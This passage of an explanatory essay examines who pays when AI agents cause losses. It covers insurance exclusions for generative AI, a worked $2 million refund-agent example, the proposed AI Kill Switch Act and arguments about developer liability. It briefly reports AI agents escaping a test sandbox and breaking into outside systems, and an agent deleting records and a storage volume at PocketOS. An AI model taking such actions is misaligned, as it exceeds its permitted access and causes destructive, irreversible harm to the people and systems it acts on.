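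Much of the US insurance market uses standard forms from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies, which cover claims such as a customer's fall on a wet floor. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (roughly, harms such as libel) arising out of generative AI (wording reprinted in the trade publication PropertyCasualty360, 2025). ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including code. Nearly every agent built on a language model fits that definition.

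These exclusions matter less for security failures than the attention they have received suggests. General liability policies mostly cover injuries and physical damage, and ISO's standard policy doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property. Even before CG 40 47 existed, the marketplace's insurer could probably have refused to pay for mistaken refunds. The exclusion would matter far more to a company whose agent opened the wrong valve in a factory.

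Errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from faulty professional work, is more relevant to the refunds. A security researcher at the insurer Coalition suggests in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that it may cover some incorrect chatbot answers. But insurers are restricting it too. Berkley has written what it calls an absolute exclusion for these policies and for those that protect directors. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusion applies to the "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person or entity". "Any person" could include a criminal, so if a fraudster used a chatbot to forge the courier's email, Berkley could argue that the exclusion applied even if a human clerk had paid the refunds.

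Nobody seems to know how common these exclusions are. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use ISO's forms, but a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. He would benefit if they did, because companies that lose their cover are his potential customers.

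If a policy doesn't mention AI, the deployer may have "silent" cover, meaning the insurer has to pay because it never excluded the risk. The law firm Fenwick compares this to the early years of cyber risk, when insurers found that old policies might cover hacking, then excluded it and sold separate cyber policies.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly moved toward covering losses caused by AI. Coalition (2024) widened its definition of a security failure to include one caused by AI. Coalition's *AI Coverage* gives the example of a business that has to stop work because its AI customer service tool is down. In a table of its model clauses, the Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, marked all the insuring clauses in cyber policies as likely to give at least some affirmative cover.

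Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives three reasons why insurance may not fully cover a loss caused by AI. An insurer may set a much lower limit for AI claims, such as $500,000 in a $5 million policy. Some insurers also refuse to cover a single AI failure that affects many customers at once. Finally, insurers usually write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss, so there may be no insured security failure when a company's own agent deletes records using valid credentials, as happened at PocketOS.

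| Policy | What it mainly covers | What insurers have done about AI | Would it cover the $40,000 of refunds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury and physical damage | Optional exclusions from January 2026 | Probably not, with or without the exclusion |
| Errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from faulty work | Some very broad exclusions | Perhaps, if the policy has no AI exclusion |
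| Cyber | Security failures, data breaches and some fraud | Some insurers expressly include AI | Doubtful, because nobody broke in |
| Specialist AI cover | Losses from AI errors | A small, new market | Perhaps, if the marketplace was negligent |

Testudo's policy, in the last row, covers a third party's financial loss from negligent errors arising from AI output. Independent Agent reports that Testudo would not initially insure AI developers, or vendors that customise a model to build their own product. The marketplace might qualify if it used a vendor's agent without customising it.

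A company can't tell from the words "cyber insurance" whether its policy covers accidents caused by its AI agents. To find out, it would have to describe a specific accident to its insurer and ask for a written answer.

### A $2 million loss

Suppose the refund agent instead wrongly pays out $2 million from the sellers' balances over a weekend, and the buyers disappear with the money. The marketplace's contract requires it to reimburse the sellers. It pays an AI vendor $60,000 a year for the agent, and the vendor's liability is capped at that amount. The marketplace's insurance policy excludes losses caused by AI.

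If a court also put 40% of the blame on the vendor, because its model was known to treat unverified emails as genuine, the vendor would owe $800,000 without the cap. The cap would reduce its share to $60,000, and the marketplace would bear the remaining $1.94 million, or 97% of the loss.

Each later row in the table changes only one term. Where the insurer pays, the marketplace pays the first $100,000.

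| Change | Sellers bear | Marketplace bears | Vendor bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,940,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| The court finds the vendor blameless | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The cap rises to five years' fees | $0 | $1,700,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| The contract has no cap | $0 | $1,200,000 | $800,000 | $0 |
| The vendor indemnifies the marketplace in full | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
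| The insurer drops its AI exclusion | $0 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $1,840,000 |
| The insurer covers AI up to $500,000 | $0 | $1,440,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 |
| The sellers' contract leaves such losses with them | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Negotiating a cap five times as high moves only 12% of the loss to the vendor. Insurance without an exclusion helps the marketplace far more. An insurer that has paid can usually pursue the vendor in the marketplace's place, but the cap would limit its recovery to the same $60,000.

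The last row is the worst result, because the sellers neither chose nor controlled the agent. They have no contract with the vendor, and courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A clause in the marketplace's terms could make them bear the whole $2 million loss, unless a court refused to enforce it.

The sellers' recovery also depends on whether the marketplace or its insurer can pay. If the marketplace had only $700,000 left, plus the vendor's $60,000, the sellers would lose $1.24 million in the first row even though their contract entitled them to the full amount.

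AB 316 wouldn't change any of these figures, because the marketplace's duty comes from its contract and the marketplace doesn't need to blame the agent. The European directive wouldn't change them either, because it doesn't cover a business's lost balance. To help these sellers, a legislator would have to restrict the clause in the last row or require the marketplace to carry insurance.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

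The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the best-known proposal about agents in the U.S. Congress, would not compensate victims. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the admission may have sped up the bill's introduction but can't have been the original reason for it.

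The bill would make the largest AI companies maintain a way to stop their models, cut off users and shut a system down completely. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and are offered to others by a company that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or stop the system. The maximum fine for a violation would be $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day if a company ignored an emergency order. A company could appeal an order but would have to obey it in the meantime.

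Under Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill, incidents count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not apply to the incident most often used to justify it. Some of the agents did run on a model that was on sale, and a lawyer could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had left the sandbox. The bill shouldn't depend on that argument, and legislators could cover the case by excluding only tests that stay within their intended environment.

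The exclusion would also weaken the reporting duty. Anthropic's three incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing training and test runs. Even where the duty applied, the report would go to the department, not the victim, and would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Services Australia could have kept running its flawed server while an American agency knew about the flaw.

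A requirement to be able to stop a system can't recover money already lost, but it is still worth having. It might have shortened some incidents, and it doesn't rely on a particular technical test that companies could complain is out of date.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce it again in January.

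Senators were discussing something closer to a liability rule. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They had published no text by mid-September. A duty limited to catastrophes would not help the sellers, and the same draft would override state AI laws, possibly including some that help people with smaller losses.

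### Should developers bear more of the loss?

The best reason to put more of the loss on developers is that one repair can protect every customer. Suppose a vendor's model treats forged emails as genuine, and its customers suffer ten losses of $2 million each year as a result. Repairing the model would cost $3 million and prevent $20 million of losses. If the vendor's liability were capped at $60,000 per customer, the repair would save it at most $600,000 in payments. If the vendor were instead liable for 40% of each loss, without caps, the repair would save it $8 million. The vendor might make the repair anyway to protect its reputation, but under the caps, the savings in liability would not cover the cost.

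Developers also know more, because they see failures across thousands of customers and can test a model before release, while the marketplace sees only its own refunds. A customer can't bargain sensibly over a fault that the developer has found but not disclosed.

Making developers pay for every loss would give deployers less reason to take precautions. For example, only the marketplace can cap its agent's daily payouts, and adding the cap would cost it a few thousand dollars. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For agents, that would often make the developer responsible for how the model treats a forged email, and the deployer responsible for how much money the agent can move.

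Another objection is the potential size of the losses. Because many companies rely on the same few models, one fault could cause thousands of losses on the same day. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. A developer facing all of those claims might go bankrupt before it had paid most of them. Smaller developers would struggle to buy insurance, which could leave the market to a few very large companies. But caps spread these losses among thousands of deployers, many of which have less money than the developer and no insurance for AI.

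Developers who give their models away are a harder case because they may earn nothing from a copy, can't see how anyone uses it and can't switch it off. Europe's exemption for non-commercial open-source software is a fair response, although it means that victims of agents built on such software can pursue only the deployer. Cairncross's warning that regulation would strangle growth is somewhat persuasive here, since the threat of unlimited claims could stop people from releasing useful models. It is less persuasive against a rule limited to faults that a commercial developer knew about and didn't disclose.

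The most dramatic incidents of 2026 don't help much with this choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both developer and deployer when their models broke into other people's systems, and had no customer to share the loss with. The PocketOS incident is a better test. If that loss were divided among those who could easily have prevented it, Railway would bear a share for the missing confirmation step and PocketOS a share for the powerful token. Cursor and Anthropic would also owe something if they could have made the agent ask before deleting a storage volume. Under ordinary software contracts, all three suppliers could probably limit their liability to roughly what PocketOS had paid them.
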